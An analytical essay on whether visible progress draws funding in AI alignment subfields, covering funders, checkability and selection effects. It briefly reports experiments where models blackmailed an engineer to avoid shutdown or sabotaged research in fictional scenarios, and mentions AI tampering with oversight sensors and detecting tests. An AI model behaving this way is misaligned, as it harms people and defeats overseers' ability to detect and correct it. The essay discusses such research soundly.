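# Reverse causation between visible progress and funding in AI alignment research

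## Alignment subfields, their funders and the comparison in dispute

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than any that exist today, reliably act as the people who build and use them intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and policy. Alignment has several subfields, each with its own problem and methods, and they have fared very differently. Some have large teams, a great deal of computing power and a steady run of results that outsiders can recognise, while others have a handful of people and little that an outsider would see as an advance. The obvious explanation is that money and staff produced the results, but results that were easy to show may also have attracted the money and staff. The difference matters to grantmakers because a poorly funded subfield would probably catch up with more money if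 the first explanation is right, but might not if the second is.

### The subfields

Of the five subfields described here, training on human preferences has spread the furthest. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. This method and its close variants are now a standard step in making commercial language models. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a compilation of events, grants and paper counts from 2005 to mid-2026, shows papers in this subfield rising from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

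Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network, not just its outputs. They typically look for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then alter the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The same compilation counts 69 papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025.

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network or whether it deceives the person supervising it. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research run them, and so do government institutes. In April 2026, a model from the AI company Anthropic became the first to finish a 32-step network-attack test run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

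Scalable oversight deals with work that people cannot judge unaided, such as a program too long for anyone to read. In one family of proposals, AI systems criticise each other's answers to make the human judge's decision easier. OpenAI announced a large team for this problem in July 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it in May 2024.

Agent foundations is the most abstract of the five subfields. Its researchers use mathematics to study how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions, hoping to understand advanced systems before anyone builds them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute took up this work in 2013 and turned to communications and policy in 2024. There has been little new activity in the subfield since about 2021.

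### Who pays

Philanthropy is the best documented source of money, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates it. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on course for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Alignment research in the strict sense receives only part of these sums, which also cover fieldbuilding, meaning training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field.

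Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a small grant-making platform, is the most convenient source for the other large donors. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information. In the table, Coefficient Giving's row comes from its own announcement and the remaining rows come from the bulletin.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
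| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Some rows overlap, so adding them would not give an accurate total. Moskovitz, for example, also funds $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. The 2026 figures are mostly targets, and some are uncertain. Longview's comes from hiring materials that it has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. The donors also fund different things. The OpenAI Foundation's money falls under a programme that includes defence against biological and cyber attacks, and Macroscopic's covers animal welfare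 as well as AI. Manifund itself puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, because it counts every grant from two whole funds. Even with these caveats, a single organisation accounts for more than half of each column, so its view of what counts as promising work carries unusual weight.

AI companies fund alignment research chiefly by employing the researchers, and figures for this spending are not available. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the companies' effort from the number of papers they publish, which leaves out unpublished work. The amounts could be very large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as showing $141 billion raised and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. One per cent of the money raised would be $1.4 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving's total commitment for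 2026. Companies give much less to outside researchers. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers set up with philanthropic partners in late 2023, has received a little over $10 million in total, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The chipmaker Nvidia has pledged more, in the form of computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

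Governments began funding the field later than philanthropists. The *Genealogy* shows public money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, with about $159 million for the UK's institute and its predecessor, though this mixes announced budgets with sums paid out. Public and private money is also pooled. The UK institute's Alignment Project makes grants of up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) puts the fund at about £27 million, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI, and reports first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

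Investors are the newest funders and the only ones who expect a return. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The *Genealogy* lists about $268 million in earlier investments in safety companies. Apart from a previous round for Goodfire, that money went to firms that sell security for AI systems. Agent foundations has no product to sell, so it can't raise money from investors.

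### Too little money, or results too hard to check

Even with these sums, many people in the field think alignment research is moving too slowly, and they disagree about why. The funding explanation is that the work has lacked money, computing power and research staff. When the UK government invited partners to join the Alignment Project, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of its AI Security Institute, called alignment one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of the time. Irving now leads Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient Giving has awarded $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

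That grant suggests that money is no longer the main constraint, at least for established researchers with a plan. Coefficient Giving says its grantmaking is limited mainly by its own staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. This is compatible with the funding explanation, since staff are a resource too and money takes years to produce trained researchers. But that delay makes the explanation harder to test, because a large rise in spending in 2026 may not affect results until much later.

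According to the checkability explanation, the trouble comes from the problems themselves. A result is checkable to the degree that a competent outsider can tell quickly, with few resources and without controversy whether it is right, and much of alignment research does badly by that standard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why in an argument about handing research over to AI agents. Developers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark, changing the training and repeating, but to align it they need to know whether it will misbehave once it is in use, which they cannot measure directly. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as behavioural tests, signals from inside the network and trials on weaker models, and reasonable experts can disagree about what that evidence implies. If this is right, a larger budget buys more indirect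 evidence without settling how to interpret it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents did the research, so money bought research labour almost directly. The agents worked on ten known alignment failures, all of which a public benchmark or an automated audit could score, and made headway. Extra labour therefore does yield results where a score exists. The experiment included no problems without a score, and the paper acknowledges that the gains may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiment therefore does not test the disputed part of the checkability explanation, which is the claim that extra labour achieves little on problems without a score.

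A subfield can be both poorly funded and hard to check, but the two explanations differ on what would happen if agent foundations received interpretability's budget. If the funding explanation is right, agent foundations should, after some delay, begin to produce results at roughly the rate interpretability does. If the checkability explanation is right, researchers would publish many more papers without agreeing much more about which of them were right.

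### Comparing one subfield with another

Nobody can rerun the history of alignment research with a bigger budget. Comparing subfields seems like the best alternative, because they differ in resources and in how easily their results can be checked. Training on human preferences has plenty of money and visible results, while agent foundations has little of either. These two cases seem to suggest a general relationship between funding and visible results.

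Such a line would show a correlation, a tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together, as household size and grocery bills do. The correlation at issue here is across subfields, between resources and visible progress, meaning progress that outsiders can see and credit. Visible progress may or may not be progress towards safe AI.

No published study seems to have estimated this correlation properly. The *Genealogy* comes closest. It compares about $680 million of grants, sorted by subfield, with paper counts, and calculates how many papers each subfield would have at the field's average rate per dollar. Interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as its $1.04 million in grants would predict, while scalable oversight and agent foundations have fewer than predicted. Taken at face value, these results count against the view that money explains output.

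For now, the comparison between subfields rests on a general impression of which are well funded and which are making progress, not on measurement. Paper counts measure attention, which may or may not be progress, and the keyword searches behind them are noisy. The funding data are weaker still, because they omit what AI companies spend on their own interpretability teams and record investors' money separately. Including Goodfire's earlier $50 million round alone would multiply interpretability's recorded funding by almost fifty and eliminate the 37-fold gap, so the gap is too fragile to support either explanation. The compilation also presents its explanation of why money and attention moved as an interpretation open to dispute.

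If the impression is accurate and the correlation is strong, money may well have produced some of the results. But other causes could produce the same correlation, either alone or alongside that effect.

One possible explanation is a common cause, a third factor that raises both funding and visible progress. For example, primary-school children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have also had more lessons. In alignment research, the common cause could be how easy results are to check. When a subfield's results are easy to check, its researchers can spot their mistakes and improve quickly, and a donor with no technical training can see that the work is going well. Funding and visible progress would then both be high, even if neither had much influence on the other.

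Reverse causation occurs when the supposed effect brings about the supposed cause. Homes with a dehumidifier tend to be damper than homes without one because owners buy the machine to deal with damp, but a naive visitor might think the machine causes it. In alignment, the supposed cause is funding and the supposed effect is progress. Causation is reversed if a group publishes a striking result and donors then give money because of it. Checkability can also start this sequence by making the striking result possible and easy to recognise.

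Selection is any process that keeps or drops projects, people or subfields according to their results. If a football club lets its weakest juniors go at the end of every season, then after five years the players who have had the most coaching will also be the best in the club, even if the coaching taught them nothing. A funder selects in the same way when it renews the grants of subfields with visible results and lets the others lapse. The subfields that have received the most money over the years will then be those with the most visible results, whatever the money contributed.

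## Checkable results, visible progress and real progress

Common cause, reverse causation and selection all depend on how checkable results are. Checkability has three parts: the resources needed to test a result, the time it takes to reach a verdict, and how far competent judges agree on that verdict.

A result can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. A large drug trial is slow and expensive, but most specialists accept its outcome. Critics can read a new novel in a weekend and still disagree about it decades later. In alignment, disagreement is often the hardest problem, because a funder can pay for an expensive test and wait for a slow one but can't make people agree on what the test means. The table gives rough judgements for four kinds of claim that alignment researchers make.

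| Claim | Cost of checking | Delay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof is valid | low | minutes to days | almost complete |
| A model reaches a certain score on a public test | low to moderate | days | high |
| A pattern inside a network stands for a particular concept | moderate | months to years | partial |
| A training method will keep much more capable models aligned | very high | years | low |

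Visibility is distinct from checkability, since outsiders can notice and credit a result without being able to check it. In one well-known exercise, researchers at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and some did. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The scene is easy to picture, but it is much harder to establish what it implies about models in real companies. By contrast, hardly anyone outside the subfield hears of a machine-checked theorem, even though its validity is beyond dispute. Checkability still tends to increase visibility, because outsiders can credit a checkable result without taking the researchers' word for it.

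Tractability, or how much a given effort produces, is also distinct from checkability, though the two often go together in practice. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, yet anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. A researcher can easily write down a plausible theory of how AI systems will develop goals, but nobody may be able to test it for years.

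None of these properties determines how important a problem is. Real progress makes advanced AI systems more likely to be aligned, whether or not anyone can show that it does, so some of it never becomes visible.

### Legible and illegible problems

Writers on alignment usually call something "legible" when outsiders can see and understand it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies the word to problems rather than results. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well deploy the system or allow its deployment anyway. Dai treats legibility as a matter of degree and uses the two classes as a simplification.

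Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons and models that express a wish for human extinction. For illegible problems, he points to *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of his own earlier writings. One entry is the possibility that human morality is largely a by-product of competition for status, which would have frightening consequences if powerful systems acted on it. Another is that AI could corrupt people's values by giving them enormous power.

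Dai argues that if leaders hold an AI system back until a legible problem is solved, solving that problem brings deployment forward. That leaves less time for the illegible problems, which weren't delaying deployment. For someone mainly concerned with existential risk, work on highly legible problems may therefore have low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this drawback. Dai also argues that making such a problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

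Many of the replies under the post dispute the premise that leaders would wait. One commenter calls it the "halt assumption" and points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expects competition to push companies to deploy a system even after someone had shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai answered one such objection by restating the argument for problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". The restated argument is logically sound, but it covers only problems that really do delay releases. A third commenter doubts that a poor specification of how a model should behave would slow Anthropic down. If that commenter is right, improving the specification makes the model better without bringing its release forward, and the argument gives no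 reason to avoid that work.

Another reply is that researchers may need to solve some legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. Dai attributes this argument to Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human preferences, but the reconstruction is Dai's own. For example, aligning today's models may build the knowledge and skill needed to align systems that humans can no longer supervise. Dai asks how strong that dependence really is, and whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

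John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that legible work can do harm but distrusts the reasoning about deployment dates, under which a straightforward improvement counts as harmful because of how other people might respond to it. He worries instead that solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse. His main example is training on human preferences. The usual concern is that this method rewards answers that look good to people, including answers that have fooled them.

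Dai compares legible and illegible problems with everything else held equal. The most important reply for comparing subfields is one commenter's objection that the two kinds of problem differ in tractability. Once researchers can demonstrate a failure in an experiment, they can also measure whether a remedy works, so problems tend to become easier to solve as they become more legible. Another commenter suspects that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. If either is right, a funder who prefers legible problems may be choosing well.

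Dai also expects problems that are illegible to leaders to be illegible to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. This would produce much the same pattern of spending as the checkability explanation. But Dai sorts problems by whether decision-makers understand them, which is different from whether a competent outsider can test a result. Company leaders can easily understand that a model might deceive its developers, but no test can yet prove that a training method has stopped it from doing so. Results in scalable oversight are also hard to check, yet OpenAI's leaders understood the problem well enough in 2023 to promise it a fifth of the company's computing power. Money can therefore reach a subfield because its problem is easy to explain, and researchers who treated the two properties as one would wrongly attribute that funding to checkable results.

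### What exactly has someone checked?

Suppose a researcher in agent foundations proves that any agent meeting four conditions will let its operators switch it off. A proof-checking program can easily confirm the proof, and no competent judge will dispute the result. But the theorem matters for alignment only if real AI systems meet the four conditions, at least approximately, and the program can't check that. Whether they do is among the hardest questions in alignment research to check, because modern training methods weren't designed to produce systems that meet such conditions, and experts disagree about whether idealised agents are a good guide to real models.

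Checkability is therefore a property of individual claims. A subfield is checkable to the extent that researchers can check the claims that would make its results important. Agent foundations does badly on that measure despite its proofs.

Experiments can have the same gap between what researchers have measured and what they want to know. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 on three fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time. They then generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this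 training data reduced it to about 1%.

The problem looked almost solved on the test alone. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Similarly, training on such scenarios took the blackmail rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training examples. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

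The researchers also trained a model on examples in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These examples looked much less like the test, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on an older version of the broad audit. A good test score can therefore accompany real progress, but the researchers could distinguish the two cases only by using a second measure that their training had not targeted.

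That second measure is also limited. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of work from August 2026, describes audits made with its tool Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment. So the experiment compares a narrow proxy with a broader one, and neither measures real progress directly. It still shows that visible progress on a checkable test can far exceed progress on a better measure.

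### Sparse autoencoders: a verdict revised twice

The record of the sparse autoencoder, the best-known recent method in interpretability, suggests that the field is no safer from this problem, even though its researchers can alter a network and observe what happens. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for a single concept.

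Researchers first found features for DNA sequences and legal language in small models, then extended the method to commercial systems such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. They could calculate how closely the rewritten activity matched the original and have a language model score how well a description of a feature predicted the feature's behaviour. Both checks were easy to run, but neither showed whether the features were the concepts the model used, because nobody had a list of those concepts to compare them with.

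In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of recognising requests with harmful intent, including some disguised in ways not found in the training data. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new disguises, and additional training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

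Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had a similar experience. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks like spotting poor-quality data, but simple alternatives did about as well. An informal account of such experiments, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes researchers who were "initially tricked by promising results" and whose improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

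*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that the earlier checks could mislead, because a method that had learned much less could pass them almost as well. The researchers built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check how many each autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic version of the experiment, all four designs they tested reproduced the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose important parts were fixed at random values or kept close to them. These constrained versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of precise edits to the model.

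The negative verdict has also needed some correction. An earlier benchmark had found sparse autoencoders worse than simple methods at steering, which here means making a model bring a chosen topic into its answers. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, since someone who wants to steer towards baseball has to know which feature stands for baseball. They used forum posts that users had already tagged by topic to choose and label features. With these labels, the method came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a common way of retraining a model with less computing power, though asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

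By late 2026 sparse autoencoders had become useful for purposes more modest than taking a whole model apart. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call them valuable for studying safety-relevant behaviour in Anthropic's models, such as signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. They report that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them irrelevant to safety. The larger ambition has lost support. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where experiments could measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift at Anthropic towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

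Outsiders who assessed interpretability in 2024 would have given it credit that researchers partly withdrew in 2025 and partly restored in 2026. The subfield has many visible results, but its most important claims took about two years to check. Simply calling it "checkable" exaggerates how much it differs from agent foundations.

### Eight units against two

Differences in visibility distort comparisons of progress between subfields. Suppose two subfields have each made 10 units of real progress. Outsiders can see 80% of the progress in the first, perhaps because much of it appears as better test scores, but only 20% in the second, because most of it consists of clearer concepts and abandoned mistakes. They therefore record 8 units for the first subfield and 2 for the second, and conclude that the first has made four times as much progress, even though the entire difference comes from what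 they can see.

If R is real progress and s is the share of it that outsiders can see, recorded progress is V = s × R. Differences in s alone do not create a correlation between recorded progress and funding. If money went to subfields without regard to s, the errors in V would mostly be noise and would tend to hide a true relationship. But if subfields with a high s also receive more money, the differences can create one. Suppose the first subfield received $80 million and the second $20 million.

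| | First subfield | Second subfield |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $80 million | $20 million |
| Real progress | 10 units | 10 units |
| Visible share | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded progress | 8 units | 2 units |
| Recorded progress per $10 million | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Real progress per $10 million | 1.25 units | 5 units |

The two subfields made equal real progress, although the first received four times as much money, so the second achieved four times as much per dollar. This difference is not visible in the record, where progress rises in proportion to funding, at one unit per $10 million. The example does not show how much further money would achieve in either subfield, since the first may have had harder problems or may already have used up its best ideas.

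Besides leaving out real progress, the record can include progress that is not real, such as a better test score without better behaviour elsewhere. If observers credit the first subfield with 3 units of this kind, the record becomes 11 against 2, and the first subfield appears to have made more progress than it has. Subfields with many tests offer more opportunities for this error because they have more scores that can rise without real progress.

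The common measures of progress introduce their own distortions. Benchmarks don't capture progress in subfields that lack them. A count of progress based on experiments like the one in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* would show none in scalable oversight, even if its researchers had learned a great deal.

Another flaw in counts of papers and citations is that they depend directly on resources. A subfield that doubles its staff will probably publish more papers even if the new researchers discover nothing important. It will also collect more citations, because researchers mostly cite work close to their own and the subfield now has more researchers. Funding does cause these higher counts, but they are not real progress. A study that compared funding with papers or citations would find a positive correlation for this reason alone.

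An observer who knew what share of a subfield's progress was visible could calculate its real progress by dividing the recorded progress by that share. Here, 8 divided by 0.8 and 2 divided by 0.2 both give 10. But nobody knows the share for any alignment subfield. If the second subfield's share could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, its 2 recorded units could represent anywhere from 5 to 20 real units, so it could be well behind the first subfield or well ahead of it.

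Researchers in a subfield with few visible results have an obvious reason to believe that their share is low, and sometimes they will be right. A commenter under Dai's post, who had given up earnings to work on neglected problems, admitted that when work is illegible, outsiders cannot tell who is gradually making something worthwhile understandable and who is wasting time.

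## The argument that visible progress attracts funding

Grantmakers are outsiders in most of the subfields they pay for, and they have to choose between projects whether or not they can tell which ones are any good. Their choices are the starting point for the argument that the link between money and progress runs backwards, at least in part:

1. Subfields differ in checkability, so outsiders see and credit results from some of them far more often than from others.
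2. Funders give more to work whose results they can see.
3. Researchers stay where they get results and leave where they don't.
4. So resources and visible progress would go together across subfields even if money had no effect on progress.

If visible progress attracts funding, the two would be correlated whether extra money achieved a great deal or nothing, so the correlation is only weak evidence of how much extra money achieves. The argument doesn't require anyone to believe that money really does nothing, since an interpretability team can't study a network without computers.

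Money and staff are both resources, so a weaker form of the argument would still hold if either the premise about funders or the premise about researchers were false. The argument also doesn't require subfields to differ in checkability, because luck or an easier problem might give one subfield more results than another, and money would still follow. Differences in checkability explain why the same subfields would produce more results year after year.

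The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that problems in checkable subfields are tractable enough to produce at least some successes. An easy test can reveal failure as clearly as success. Anyone can check whether a perpetual-motion machine runs, for example, but inventors of these machines don't get grants because none has ever worked.

### Past results, expected results and a common cause

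The simplest version of the argument is that past results attract funding. This is reverse causation in the strict sense, and it is detectable from the dates because the results come before the grants.

Expected results can attract funding too, so funding can come before progress without causing it, just as shops stock up on sunscreen before a hot spell. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Philosophy faculty member examines hypothesis vs exploratory funding divide*, the philosopher Chris Haufe concludes that American federal research money tends to go to projects with a realistic chance of proving what they set out to prove. Applicants often run a pilot study to strengthen their case. Alignment funders also pay for organisations that don't exist yet. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) counts headhunting founders as part of the job. A new organisation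 has no results to reward, although its founders may.

When a funder makes a grant because it expects a result, the grant and the result share a common cause, since a result that hasn't happened yet can't bring about a grant. Whatever makes the result likely, such as a good idea or a tractable problem, leads first to a favourable forecast, which attracts the grant, and later to the result. This works only if funders forecast reasonably well. If they guessed at random and money had no effect, funding and results would not be correlated.

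Checkability can also increase funding and visible progress separately, even if the funder has no view about the likely results. A foundation officer who has to justify grants to a board may prefer proposals with a clear measure of success, whatever the odds of meeting it. The same measure later speeds up the research.

| Version | What the funder responds to | Which comes first | What would count against it |
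|---|---|---|---|
| Past results draw money | published results | results | large grants to subfields with no results yet |
| Expected results draw money | a forecast | money | funders who forecast no better than chance |
| Checkability raises both | a clear test of success | either | a correlation that persists among equally checkable subfields |

These differences matter when using dates to try to settle the question. If money had arrived before results in every subfield, past results could not explain the funding. That still would not show that the money had produced the progress, because a funder with good judgement pays early for work that seems likely to succeed.

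Funding and progress can also cause each other, as when a good result brings in a grant that pays for the next one. Attributing the whole correlation to one direction then overstates the effect in that direction.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, describes how such a process could work among alignment researchers. The post opens with the old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth uses "streetlighting" to mean working on easy problems rather than those that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. Wentworth assumes that most of the field does this, referring doubters to earlier essays, and explains how it could have happened.

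The explanation begins with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, recent computer-science graduates who enter alignment through a training programme or a short grant. Alice chooses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she understands much better why the problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI.

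Bob chooses debate, a scalable oversight method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After the same few months he has some small but tangible outputs and feels that he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep funding him. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to hold alignment back. But anyone can see that Bob is producing something, and it is hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

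Wentworth suggests that if Alice had stayed, she might have continued without progress until she burned out, or until her funders correctly saw that she had no outputs and stopped her grant. If the same thing happens to hundreds of people, most of those who remain will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems are valuable.

This can happen without anyone being foolish. Alice judges her own progress accurately, and the funders are right that she has produced nothing they can see. But when she leaves, the field loses her understanding of why the problem is hard, which may be the most useful thing either of them learned. If she leaves by choice, she does so before any funder has made a decision, so a study of grant renewals would miss her.

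Wentworth writes about "easy" problems rather than checkable ones, but Bob's problem is both tractable and visible, since a few months of work produce results that outsiders can see. Only the visibility directly affects the funders' decision. If Bob had made the same progress in a form no outsider could recognise, he would have been as likely as Alice to lose his funding at renewal.

The post also applies selection to AI companies. An imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build human-level AI but needs a safety strategy, so he consults two prominent thinkers. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's view, read generously, might sometimes permit racing, and Sam adopts it as company policy because it is convenient, regardless of how checkable it is. If company leaders do choose this way, commercial interest could be another reason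 some subfields have money, even if all subfields were equally checkable.

Wentworth doubts that selection explains everything, because individual newcomers also seem to drift towards easy problems before any selection has taken place. He calls this "flinching away" and gives the example of a third newcomer, Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice. Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases the tampering would make a failure undetectable, so researchers could no longer improve a method by seeing where it went wrong. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without accurate sensors, but within seconds she sees no way to begin and turns back to something easier.

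The justification for the easier work comes afterwards. Carol may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it, or say that solving an easier version is still useful progress. She may say that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Most often, in Wentworth's view, she doesn't ask whether the easier work helps, because the people around her treat it as useful.

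Selection produces abandoned projects and lapsed grants, which a researcher could count, whereas flinching happens in someone's head before a project exists. The claim that someone flinched is also hard to refute, because Wentworth holds that a person who loses one justification will promptly find another, so nothing Carol could say would clear her. Yet some of her justifications are respectable methods. Mathematicians who can't prove a theorem in general often prove a special case first, and sometimes they learn from it how to prove the rest. The argument about funding doesn't depend on flinching, but flinching would strengthen the premise about researchers, because they would gather where results are easy to get even without a funder's encouragement.

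### Eight to one after three rounds

A small difference in how funders treat projects can add up quickly. For example, a funder might give equal grants to 100 projects with visible output and 100 without, then after each round renew 80% of the projects with visible output and 40% of the others.

| | Projects with visible output | Projects without |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 80 | 40 |
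| After two rounds | 64 | 16 |
| After three rounds | 51 | 6 |

After three rounds, 51% of the first group survive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) and 6% of the second (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064), a ratio of eight to one. The preference in any single round is only two to one, which seems fairly mild, but the ratio doubles with each round.

The funding may not have improved anyone's work. If researchers who lose their grants carry on unpaid and work just as well as before, then funding has no effect on results, even though projects with visible output hold eight times as many grants as the rest.

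Real subfields contain both kinds of project, which reduces the difference between subfields. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects in one subfield have visible output, compared with 20 of 100 in another, and that each project keeps its type. After three rounds, the first subfield has about 42 funded projects and the second about 15, or nearly three times as many in the first.

The mix of projects in the second subfield has also changed. Only a fifth had visible output at the start, but about 10 of the 15 survivors do. No project has improved, but an observer might conclude that the subfield had become much more productive under the funder's guidance.

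The ratio also depends on new grants. If the funder started 100 new projects of each kind after every round, about 295 projects with visible output and 162 without would be running after the third round, a ratio of less than two to one. The renewal rates are invented, and a separate calculation would be needed to find how strong a correlation realistic rates would produce.

### Is it a mistake to favour tractable problems?

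Wentworth's post drew divided reviews on LessWrong, the forum where it appeared. One reviewer gave it minus four points and argued that much of what it calls streetlighting is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, but accepted that streetlighting is sometimes a problem. Another gave it plus four and found its account of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve the whole problem.

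Funders have good reasons to favour tractable problems. Money spent on a problem that nobody knows how to approach will produce nothing. Theorists also disagree about which hard problems are central to alignment, so a funder who resolved to support only those would have to choose between incompatible lists, and could end up paying for many years of work on an irrelevant problem. But solving a tractable problem is worthwhile only if the solution helps to align advanced AI, and outsiders usually find that much harder to judge than whether the researchers solved the problem.

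The disagreement is about whether funders choose well, and it does not affect the causal argument. Wentworth in effect acknowledges this by noting that, under the selection model, the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. Similarly, a football club may be right to keep its best juniors, but a parent who credits their skill entirely to the coaching is still mistaken.

The mistake can be especially large when the funder is right. Suppose $10 million buys three results in a tractable subfield and one in a hard subfield. A sensible funder gives the tractable subfield $50 million and the hard one $10 million, and they produce 15 results and one result respectively. An observer who sees that an extra $40 million went with 14 extra results may recommend giving the hard subfield another $40 million to catch up. That money would produce only four more results there, compared with 12 in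 the tractable subfield, so the funder's preference was correct and the observer's forecast was far too high. Money has a real effect in both subfields, but comparing them greatly exaggerates its effect in the hard one.

The reviewer who gave minus four also said that alignment is growing every year, including many approaches in agent foundations. If so, selection hasn't eliminated that kind of work. But the selection argument is about shares of the field, and a subfield's share can fall even as it grows.

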